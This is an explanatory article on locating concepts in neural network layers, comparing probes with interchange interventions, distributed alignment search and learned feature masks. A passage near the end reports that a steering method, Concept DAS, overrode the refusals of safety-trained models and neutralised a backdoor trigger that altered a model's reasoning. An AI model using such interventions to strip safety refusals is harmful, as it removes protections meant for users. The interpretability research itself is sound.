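# Locating concepts across neural network layers with learned linear and sparse features

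## What it means to locate a concept in a layer

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, in steps that a person can follow. A language model may represent intermediate quantities as it works, such as a carried digit when it adds two numbers or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Much of the field's research tries to find out whether a network represents such a quantity, at what point in its processing, and in what form. Researchers usually test this by copying a small part of the network's internal state from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as it would if only that quantity had changed.

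A network's internal state consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer takes in a vector and produces another, and these intermediate vectors are the network's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network then keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so the output remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Identifying an activation therefore requires both a layer and a token position, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the token "25". This location is called a site. A site can also be a component inside a layer, such as the output of an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens.

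The claim that a model "represents" the carry at layer 12 can mean three different things, each needing different evidence. The carry is *decodable* at layer 12 if an observer can work it out from the activations there. The network *uses* the carry there if later layers, and ultimately the output, depend on the part of the activation vector that encodes it. The network *computes* the carry there if earlier layers held only the digits and layer 12 turned them into a carry.

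One of these can easily hold without the others. The ones digits of the two numbers determine the carry, so a strong enough classifier with access to both digits can decode the carry from activations before the network has computed it. A carry that layer 8 computes also stays in the residual stream at layers 9, 10 and 11, where the network can use it without recomputing it.

### Why a probe shows only that a concept is decodable

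Decodability is the easiest of these to test. A researcher runs the network on some thousands of inputs, saves the activation h at one site, labels each input with the property in question, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from h. This classifier is a probe. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where training sets W and b, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later others did the same with the hidden states of a translation network.

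A probe's score is computed from only the activations at one site and the labels. Deleting the later layers or giving them random weights would not change the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy can't be evidence about what those layers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, classes decodability as a fairly coarse, correlational claim, and mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A low score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

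*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small network to show that a probe can recover a value that the output does not depend on. The network adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly. But on the input (1, 2, 3), where the units hold 3, 6 and 3, overwriting the first unit with any number leaves the output at 6.

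A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how researchers introduced control tasks to catch this. A control task gives each word type a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its score is little evidence about the network. Control tasks are a useful check on the probe, but they don't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

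An obvious fix is to delete what the probe found and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, used a linear probe to locate a property's direction, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in performance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the probe's direction at layer 20 into features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations in terms of a large dictionary of features) and checked which of these features most affected the model's True or False answer. Only about 12% of the probe's top features were also among the model's top features. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it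 on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and measured on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the exact ratio is not reliable, but the ordering held across five random seeds.

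Removing a direction shows that something in it matters. It is much weaker evidence that the direction holds this particular concept, because damaging any important part of the vector can change the answer. A sharper test would set the concept to a different, specific value and predict the exact output that should result. This requires an explicit hypothesis about how the network solves the task.

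### Causal models and interchange interventions

The hypothesis is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a rule for computing each variable from others. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with schoolbook addition. The causal model starts from the tens and ones digits of two numbers. The carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits, and the front part is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the last digit is 2, and the front part is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which gives 42.

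In a second sum, 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. An interchange intervention runs the causal model on 17 + 25, the base input, but sets the carry to 0, its value for 30 + 47, the counterfactual input. The front part becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the last digit is still 2, and the causal model outputs 32.

The researcher then does the same to the network:

1. Run it on "30+47=" and save the activation at the chosen site.
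2. Run it on "17+25=", and at that site overwrite the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its saved value.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the output.

An output of 32 counts in favour of the hypothesis. What makes this a good test is that 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. If the swap does nothing, the output stays at 42. If it transplants everything about the other sum, the output is 77. Only a change to the carry alone should give 32. (Whether real language models hold a carry at all is an open question; the example is there to fix the idea.)

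The overwritten part only takes values that the network produces on some real input. Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer such swaps over adding noise or setting activations to a constant. Many papers call this kind of swap activation patching, though some also use that name for the other two methods.

One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the causal model's:

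IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b | Π ← c) = H(b | X ← c) ]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, c) in a dataset D, where b is the base input and c is the counterfactual. H(b | X ← c) is the causal model's output on b when the variable X is set to its value on c. N(b | Π ← c) is the network's output on b when Π, the selected part of the activation, is set to its value on c. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Mueller and colleagues first discard every example in which the network gets the base or counterfactual input wrong without intervention, because a causal model of correct addition does not describe mistakes.

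*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) writes the same quantity as an expected value over interventions, which reduces to ordinary task accuracy when the base and counterfactual inputs are the same. It credits the measure to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which used interchange interventions to train a network to have a causal structure chosen in advance.

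The three-digit adder shows how much IIA and probe accuracy can differ. Take a causal model that first computes i + j and then adds k, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the counterfactual. Swapping in the counterfactual value of i + j should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Making that swap in the network unit that holds i + j still gives 6, because the output ignores that unit. Over all pairs of digit triples, the IIA at this unit is 6.7%, compared with 100% accuracy for the probe. Even the 6.7% is spurious, because it comes from pairs in which i + j is the same for both inputs. The swap should not change the output for those pairs, so a unit with no effect on the output still passes. Geiger and colleagues (2021) concentrated on what they call impactful pairs, for which the intervention should change the output.

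If the network and the causal model agree on every pair, for every variable, then the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it leaves out detail but still correctly predicts the result of every intervention it covers. The idea comes from earlier, general research on causality, where researchers wanted to define when a coarse model of a complicated system, such as the weather, is faithful to a fine-grained one. Trained networks rarely meet this standard in full, and IIA measures how close they come.

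Ordinary test performance can't show which causal model a network implements, because several causal models may solve the same task. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether a number lies between two bounds. One causal model stores the result of the check against the left bound and uses the right bound only at the end. Another stores the results of both checks and then combines them. The two models give the same output on all normal inputs, and their predictions differ only when someone changes a stored value.

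Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions under that name in 2020, and Vig and colleagues used the same kind of swap that year to study gender bias in language models. The 2021 paper turned the swap into a general procedure in which researchers write down a causal model, list candidate sites for each variable, and run the swaps at every site. These early swaps exchanged a set of neurons (individual entries of the vector), and in practice often the whole vector at a site.

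### Where probes and interventions disagree

That 2021 paper also contains one of the clearest comparisons with probing. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations. One variable in the causal model was the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, such as whether one phrase picks out a narrower class than the other. Geiger and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and tested swaps on all one million ordered pairs at each site. Probes recovered the relation at nearly every layer and token position tested, and correcting the scores with a control task changed this little, but the swaps worked at only a few sites. The best site was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase, and even there the causal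 model held for only a subset of the examples.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a newer example in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images as well as text. A probe on the full vector of 4,096 numbers reaches its ceiling in every layer, but intervening has the largest effect at layer 5. A weaker probe, restricted to a single direction, narrows the location to the first sixteen layers but still does not single out layer 5.

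In both of these cases, the probe finds too much. Huang and Chang (2025) found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that probes can also miss information that the network uses. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then compared linear probes with swaps of whole token vectors. In the final layers, a probe on the tokens covering a shape gave the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from the same tokens. Yet when they copied the vector of one shape from a two-shape image into the matching place in a one-shape image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, though that image still contained only one shape. The count could be decoded by the middle layers from the classification token, which the network uses to produce its final answer, but swapping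 that token affected the answer only in the last few layers.

In one follow-up to the middle-layer result, the source image had three shapes and the target image had one. Copying the shared shape's vector moved the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The vector pushes the answer upwards without containing the right total, so the middle-layer result doesn't show that those tokens hold the count. Huang and Chang accept that a swap alone can't establish whether a site carries reliable task information or passes along some intermediate signal. They measured how far the output shifted towards the other image's. A test against a causal model is stricter. If the variable is the count, the predicted output is 3, and an output of 2 scores as a failure. This is a good reason to insist on IIA, which tests exact predictions, rather than accept any change in the output as evidence that a site holds the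 variable.

A high IIA is evidence that the network uses a value, but it doesn't show which layer computes it. If layer 8 writes a carry into the residual stream and layer 15 is the first to read it, then swapping the carry after any layer from 8 to 14 will change the output from 42 to 32. Swaps can therefore identify a range of layers over which the value is available. The start of that range suggests where the network computes the value but doesn't prove it.

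### Choosing what to swap: featurizers

Exchanging whole vectors, called full-vector patching, is crude because a vector of several thousand numbers usually holds many things at once, and patching moves all of them. Exchanging single neurons is more precise, but it works only if each variable has its own neurons. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe this as a shortcoming of the earlier theory, which could match variables only with non-overlapping groups of neurons.

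The way out is to change coordinates before swapping. A featurizer F is an invertible map from an activation vector to a new list of numbers, and each number in the new list is a feature. Write h(b) for the activation on the base input and h(c) for the activation on the counterfactual. The intervention featurizes both vectors, copies the selected features Π from the counterfactual's list into the base's list, and inverts:

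h* = F⁻¹( features in Π from F(h(c)), all others from F(h(b)) )

The network then continues its normal computation from h*. Since F is invertible, the change of coordinates loses no information. Copying no features gives back the base vector, and copying all of them gives the counterfactual vector, whatever F is. The choice of F matters only when some, but not all, of the features are copied.

The simplest featurizer is the identity map, which leaves the vector as it is, so that the features are the neurons. With all of them selected, this is full-vector patching again. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes as its new axes the directions along which the activations vary most, then the next most, and so on, all at right angles. It needs no causal model, only a pile of activations. More generally F can be any rotation, that is, multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. A researcher can fix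 the rotation by hand or learn it by training. For a rotation, copying the feature along one unit direction r amounts to

h* = h(b) + (r·h(c) − r·h(b))·r

which slides the base vector along r until its coordinate there equals the counterfactual's, and leaves everything at right angles to r alone. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme approximately, since they rebuild the vector with some error.

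Two dimensions are enough to see why the coordinates matter. Let a network store two variables, A and B, each equal to +1 or −1, in the activation

h = A·u + B·v, with u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2

The first neuron holds (A + B)/√2 and the second holds (A − B)/√2, so each mixes A and B. The base (A, B) = (1, 1) gives h = (√2, 0), and the counterfactual (−1, −1) gives h = (−√2, 0). The possible swaps give the following results.

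| What is copied | Resulting vector | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (√2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | (−√2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (√2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate along u | (0, −√2) | −1 | 1 |
| Coordinate along v | (0, √2) | 1 | −1 |

The coordinate along u is exactly A, and copying it changes only A. Copying the first neuron changes both A and B, and copying the second changes neither. Someone who worked only with neurons would therefore wrongly conclude that the first holds A and B fused and that the second is idle.

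Neurons do even worse on other pairs. If the base stays the same and the counterfactual is (1, −1), with activation (0, √2), copying the first neuron produces (0, 0). This corresponds to A = 0 and B = 0, values that neither variable ever has. Each neuron is 0 on some inputs, but the two are never 0 together, so we can't predict what later layers would do with this vector.

*Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which a tilt of only 20 degrees, rather than 45, causes a failure. Two hidden units hold a rotated copy of two binary inputs, and the network computes "and" by outputting 1 when the un-rotated values add up to exactly 2. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, setting the first input to 1 should change the output from 0 to 1. But the first hidden unit is mostly the first input with some of the second mixed in, so replacing its base value with its counterfactual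 value makes the sum about 2.2, and the output stays at 0. If the hidden units are rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, the sum is 2 and the output changes to 1.

The right rotation is known in advance in these examples but not in a trained network, where PCA won't necessarily find it. If A and B in the two-dimensional example are independent and each value is equally common, the activations spread equally in all directions, so PCA can't distinguish u from any other direction. If A and B tend to agree, as concepts in real text often do, the direction of greatest spread is the first neuron's axis, which mixes them. Identifying u therefore requires information beyond the spread of the activations. The causal model can provide it, because u is the direction along which an exchange changes A but not B.

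## Learning a linear subspace by gradient descent

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It starts from random directions, swaps coordinates along them between pairs of inputs, compares the network's outputs with the causal model's predictions, and turns the directions slightly to reduce the mismatch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Researchers previously had to propose groups of neurons and test them one at a time, which quickly becomes impractical. Testing every choice of 16 neurons from a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, by the paper's estimate, while DAS took a little over eight minutes.

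### One training step

The researcher chooses a site and a number k, the subspace dimension. If the activation h at that site has d entries, DAS learns a d × k matrix W. Its columns are k directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Wᵀh gives the coordinates of h along these directions, and multiplying by W turns coordinates back into a vector. The swap is

h′ = h(b) + W·Wᵀ·(h(c) − h(b))

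This is the single-direction swap from the previous section, carried out along k directions at once. With k = d it becomes full-vector patching.

Take the carry again, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The causal model predicts 32. DAS puts h′ in place of h(b), runs the remaining layers, and looks at the probability the network gives to 32. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is the average negative logarithm of that probability over N pairs:

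L(W) = −(1/N) · Σ log p( y* | b, h′ )

Here y* is the causal model's output on b when the variable takes its value from c. Training updates only W and leaves the network's weights frozen, since otherwise it could build a carry into the network instead of finding one already there.

IIA would be a poor training signal because it counts only exact matches. Rotating W slightly usually changes no answer, so the gradient of IIA is usually zero. The probability of 32 changes slightly with almost every rotation, so gradient descent can use it instead.

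In pseudocode, the whole search is:

```
choose a site, a dimension k and a causal variable X
freeze all weights of the network
V ← random d × k matrix

repeat:
    W ← orthonormalise(V)
    draw a batch of pairs (b, c)
    for each pair:
        y*  ← causal model's output on b, with X set to its value on c
        h_b ← activation at the site on b
        h_c ← activation at the site on c
        h'  ← h_b + W Wᵀ (h_c − h_b)
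        p   ← network's output distribution on b, with h' at the site
    loss ← average of −log p(y*)
    V ← V − learning_rate × gradient of loss with respect to V

measure IIA on pairs not used in training
```

The gradient shows what the search responds to. Write Δ for h(c) − h(b), and g for the derivative of the loss with respect to h′, which backpropagation computes through the frozen later layers. For a single direction w, and ignoring the length constraint for a moment, the gradient is

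(w·Δ)·g + (w·g)·Δ

Δ depends only on how the two activations differ, while the other vector, g, depends on how a change at the site affects the rest of the network.

The two-dimensional network from the previous section, with h = A·u + B·v, illustrates the search. Suppose the later layers output both A and B. The base has (A, B) = (1, 1), the counterfactual has (−1, −1), and the variable to locate is A, so the causal model predicts A = −1 and B = 1 after the intervention. Let w start along the first neuron's axis, 45 degrees from u on the side of v, and turn towards u.

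| Angle between w and u | A after the swap | B after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 45° (first neuron) | −1 | −1 |
| 20° | −1.41 | 0.12 |
| 0° | −1 | 1 |

Only w = u or w = −u gives exactly the predicted result. At 20 degrees the swap already changes A, but it also moves B most of the way to zero, which a loss that depends on both values penalises.

### Keeping the directions orthonormal

The columns of W must keep unit length because the swap uses W twice. If w had length 2, the shift w(w·Δ) would be four times too large, and the coordinate would overshoot the counterfactual's value instead of copying it. Gradient descent does not enforce this constraint on its own, so implementations update an unconstrained matrix (V in the pseudocode) and derive W from it differentiably, for example by QR decomposition, which makes the columns orthonormal one after another. Geiger and colleagues used PyTorch's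 built-in orthogonal parametrisation.

They learned a full d × d rotation and swapped its first k coordinates. The swap depends only on the k columns that define those coordinates, so *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, trains only those columns, as do Mueller and colleagues. For k = 2 and d = 512, this means training 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) fits one direction per binary variable in five passes over the data, with batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of 0.001.

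*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) replaces the hard constraint with a small penalty on non-orthogonal columns. More importantly, it works on saved activations and tests whether a swap flips a separate classifier's prediction, without running the network's remaining layers. Its finding that one to five dimensions work best for telling correct from incorrect answers is therefore evidence about the classifier, as a probe's accuracy would be.

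### How the supervision differs from a probe's

For the carry, a probe's training data would include the activation on "30+47=" and the label 0. Each DAS training example instead consists of two inputs and the answer the network should give after the swap, with no label for either activation. DAS has to find a part of the activation that, when swapped, makes the network give that answer.

In the three-digit adder, a probe recovers i + j from a unit that the output ignores. Because the output ignores it, the unit's entry in g is always zero, and exchanging its value can never lower the DAS loss. DAS also requires more of its directions than a probe does, since it uses the same directions both to read the value from the counterfactual and to write it into the base, while a probe only has to read it. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, cite several studies in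 which the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it.

The difference of class means is even simpler. A researcher averages the activations of inputs with A = 1, averages those with A = −1, and subtracts. The resulting direction also includes whatever is correlated with A. Suppose A and B agree on 90% of inputs in the two-dimensional network. The mean difference then points along u + 0.8·v, about 39 degrees away from u. Swapping along it in the pair above gives A = −1.20 and B = −0.76, so B changes sign as well. DAS can avoid this even when trained on that one pair, because the correct output under the causal model is one in which A and B disagree.

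Steering with a mean difference usually adds the same vector to every input, whereas a DAS swap moves the activation by an amount that depends on the base and counterfactual inputs. If their activations already have the same coordinates in the subspace, the swap does nothing.

Unlike either alternative, DAS needs a hypothesis precise enough to predict outputs, but its loss uses very little of that hypothesis. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the causal model's output under the intervention, not on its other variables or rules. Two causal models that make the same predictions for a swap will produce the same training data and therefore the same subspace. This matters because DAS treats a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes.

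Because DAS is supervised through the model's outputs, it might also find a direction for particular answer words instead of the variable behind them. Muratore and Mathis tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the correct option. They trained subspaces at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B on questions with one set of letter labels, then relabelled the options without retraining. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace scored 100%. Swapping in the subspace's values from a digit-labelled question moved the answer to the right position in a question with the original letters on 92–96% of pairs, so the subspace seems to hold a position and not a letter. Swaps from the original letters into digit-labelled questions worked on only 45–49% of pairs, although the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model presumably also relies on something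 else when the labels are digits. DAS and the researchers' own variant performed similarly in these tests.

### Why the individual directions mean nothing

It is tempting to take the columns of a trained W one by one and ask what each stands for, but the training signal cannot tell them apart. Let Q be any k × k orthogonal matrix, and replace W by WQ, which rotates the columns among themselves. Then

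(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = W·Q·Qᵀ·Wᵀ = W·Wᵀ

The swap formula contains W only through W·Wᵀ, so rotating the columns of W within their subspace leaves every swap, every output and the loss unchanged. Conversely, two matrices with orthonormal columns span the same subspace only if they differ by such a rotation, as *Shaping the Koopman dictionary by learning on the Grassmannian* (2025), a work on dynamical systems, sets out. DAS therefore identifies at most a subspace. With k = 1 this is harmless, because only the sign of w is left undetermined. With k = 16, a plot of the activations along "direction 3" shows an arbitrary mixture, and another random start would give a different one. A sensible comparison of two runs uses their projectors W·Wᵀ rather than their columns.

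Even the subspace may not be unique, and Muratore and Mathis list this among the limitations of their method. If one direction is enough for a variable and k is 2, the second can be any direction that the later layers ignore, because swapping it as well has no further effect on the output.

### Several variables in one rotation

A causal model often has more than one intermediate variable. DAS can look for all of them at one site by learning a single rotation and dividing its coordinates into blocks: the first k₁ for one variable, the next k₂ for another, and the remainder for everything else. Each variable can take its value from a different counterfactual input:

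h′ = h(b) + W₁W₁ᵀ(h(c₁) − h(b)) + W₂W₂ᵀ(h(c₂) − h(b))

W₁ and W₂ are separate sets of columns from the same orthogonal matrix, so W₁ᵀW₂ = 0, and exchanging the coordinates in one block doesn't change those in the other. During training, Geiger and colleagues chose at random between exchanging one variable and exchanging both, so that the blocks had to work separately and together. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) writes the same construction with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that select each block, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the sum over blocks to study how language models choose pronouns. Researchers set the block sizes by hand, except in variants such as Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learn them.

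Using a rotation assumes that the blocks are at right angles to each other in the network. In the two-dimensional example, u and v happen to be perpendicular. If they were 60 degrees apart, no rotation of the plane would separate A from B exactly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the change of coordinates as any invertible matrix, which can handle axes that are not perpendicular. Invertible non-linear maps would be more general still, but Muratore and Mathis avoid them because success with a more flexible map proves less.

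Researchers can also use the block idea to search within a subspace that DAS has already found. They freeze the first rotation and train a second one on only the subspace's k coordinates, to see whether part of it holds a simpler variable. Geiger and colleagues used this to test whether a network represents a relation between two things or just the two things.

### The original experiments

The main test Geiger and colleagues used was hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z both hold or if neither does. So the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). They encoded each object as a random vector and trained a feed-forward network with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons until it made no errors, even on vectors that were not in the training data.

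They compared three causal models, all of which solve the task. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second stores only whether w = x. The third stores only the identity of w and does all the computation in the final step. For each causal model, they ran DAS at each layer, using 640,000 examples to train the rotation. The labels were balanced, so 50% is chance. The table gives the best IIA over the six combinations of layer width and subspace size, next to the best result from a search over groups of adjacent neurons.

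| Variables in the causal model | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Both equalities | Neuron groups | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Left equality only | DAS | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Left equality only | Neuron groups | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Identity of first object | DAS | 52% | 55% | 52% |
| Identity of first object | Neuron groups | 50% | 51% | 54% |

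At layer 1 the network holds both equalities in a form that can't be seen from neurons alone. By layer 3 they can no longer be swapped separately, as expected if the network has merged them into the answer. The second search, inside the subspace for w = x, found no trace of the identity of w (51% at best), so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

In one case, the left equality at layer 3, DAS scored 50% and the neuron search 57%. DAS could have matched the search, since a rotation can reproduce any grouping of neurons. Gradient descent may therefore have settled on a poor solution. Geiger and colleagues say that the random starting point matters, so they report the best of three runs.

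The second experiment used a BERT model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The causal model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Geiger and colleagues searched for both variables in the vector of the classification token, from which BERT computes its prediction. With 256 dimensions per variable, the IIA was 67% at layer 7, 100% at layer 9 and 86% at layer 11.

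Here the second search gave a different result, splitting the layer 9 subspace for word entailment almost perfectly into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, though later layers could still work out the relation from the words. A perfect IIA had not been enough to distinguish these two possibilities. The swaps were also large, since the two blocks together took up two thirds of the vector.

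All these scores come from the training pairs, though the paper also plots accuracy on unseen pairs. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a layer that wide contains random structure that a search can exploit.

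DAS returns a subspace whatever the network contains, and swapping that subspace may not change the output as predicted. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition, in two checkpoints of a language model. The search used Boundless DAS, trained on 1,024 pairs, because a linear probe might miss a carry spread over several dimensions. The learned regions took up about half of a 4,096-dimensional vector, yet swapping them produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 held-out pairs. Scores were just as poor on the pairs used to select the intervention, so overfitting to those pairs can't explain the failure. The scores alone don't show whether the carry was not represented linearly or the search missed it.

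### Later changes to the objective

The swap formula has hardly changed since 2023. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, still combines it with cross-entropy. Most newer variants change what the network has to match after the swap.

The smallest change is to the loss. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which looks for a subspace that separates metaphorical from literal sentences, minimises the score of the original label minus the score of the desired one. It alternates between swapping literal for metaphorical and the reverse, so that the subspace has to work in both directions. The score difference does not depend on the other words in the vocabulary, and unlike cross-entropy it keeps rewarding a wider margin long after the answer has flipped.

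Grant and colleagues add a second term, because a swap can give the right output while producing an activation unlike any the network generates by itself. For each swap they collect ordinary inputs that already have the combination of values the swap should create, and average their activations into a target vector t. The added term is

½·‖h′ − t‖² − ½·cos(h′, t)

and a weight ε sets its strength relative to the usual loss. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a small synthetic network, they trained on a version of the added term alone, applied within each variable's subspace. This cut the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% either way, and the resulting subspaces transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues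 are careful to say that a smaller distance reduces the risk of misleading swaps without removing it.

Muratore and Mathis take the training target from the network's own output probabilities. The researcher specifies only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should move between them. Suppose the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the counterfactual's correct option is the fourth. Ordinary DAS would train towards a probability of 1 for A. Their method takes the probabilities that the network gives to the counterfactual's four options and trains towards the same probabilities, position by position, on the base's labels.

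The choice of training target matters most where the network is wrong. Gemma 2 2B answered about 80% of the science questions correctly. When it had answered the counterfactual question wrongly, swapping a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred that wrong answer in 86% of 111 pairs, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the officially correct answers. Training on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark, which counts only correct answers, at 71.5% against 70.0%. The 86% figure is more relevant to finding out what the network itself represents. However, the method sometimes still requires a causal model. For the carry in addition, a researcher has to solve the sum to write down the two possible answers.

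Concept DAS extends distribution matching to concepts that have no single correct output. Bao and colleagues presented it in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (ICLR 2026) as a way to steer a model towards or away from a concept. A causal model cannot specify one correct next word for "refuse this request", so the training data are contrasting sets of prompts. The objective brings the output distribution after the swap close to the one the model produces on prompts that elicit the concept. Bao and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, maximising the probability of chosen texts, tends to overfit and can make the output unnatural. Because the intervention is still a swap, it can insert or remove a concept, and the data determine its strength.

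Their evidence that Concept DAS is faithful to the model's own mechanisms comes from two case studies. It overrode the refusals of safety-trained models in one, and in the other it neutralised a backdoor, a hidden trigger that altered a model's written reasoning. In both, the steering was systematic and the models kept their general abilities. An intervention on the right variable should have few side effects, but an intervention elsewhere could have equally few. Preserved abilities are therefore weaker evidence about where a model represents a concept than a high IIA against a causal model with exact predictions.

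## Selecting sparse features with a learned mask

DAS needs the causal model from its first training step, and it has to learn new directions for every variable. Alternatively, a researcher can first choose a fixed list of features without using a causal model. These can be neurons, the principal components of a set of activations, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher then uses the causal model to find which of these features carry the variable.

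Differential binary masking (DBM) chooses features by gradient descent, which again avoids testing subsets one by one. It learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with mask value 1 takes its value from the counterfactual input, a feature with mask value 0 keeps its value from the base input, and a mask value in between mixes the two.

### Training the mask

Each feature i has one trainable number mᵢ, its logit. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

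sᵢ = σ(mᵢ / T)

T is a temperature that falls during training. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give each feature the new value

fᵢ′ = (1 − sᵢ)·fᵢ(b) + sᵢ·fᵢ(c)

where fᵢ(b) and fᵢ(c) are its values on the base and counterfactual inputs. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in DAS, but training changes only the logits. With y*, h_b and h_c as before, the procedure is:

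```
freeze the network and the featurizer F
m ← one starting logit per feature
T ← starting temperature

repeat:
    draw a batch of pairs (b, c)
    s ← sigmoid(m / T)
    for each pair:
        f' ← (1 − s) * F(h_b) + s * F(h_c)
        h' ← F⁻¹(f')
        p  ← network's output distribution on b, with h' at the site
    loss ← average of −log p(y*)
    m ← m − learning_rate × gradient of loss with respect to m
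    lower T

Π ← all features with m > 0
measure IIA on new pairs, swapping the features in Π completely
```

Mueller and colleagues lower T from 1.0 to 0.01, and Chaudhary and Geiger lower it from 10 to 0.1. The table shows the mask values for three fixed logits as T falls.

| Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

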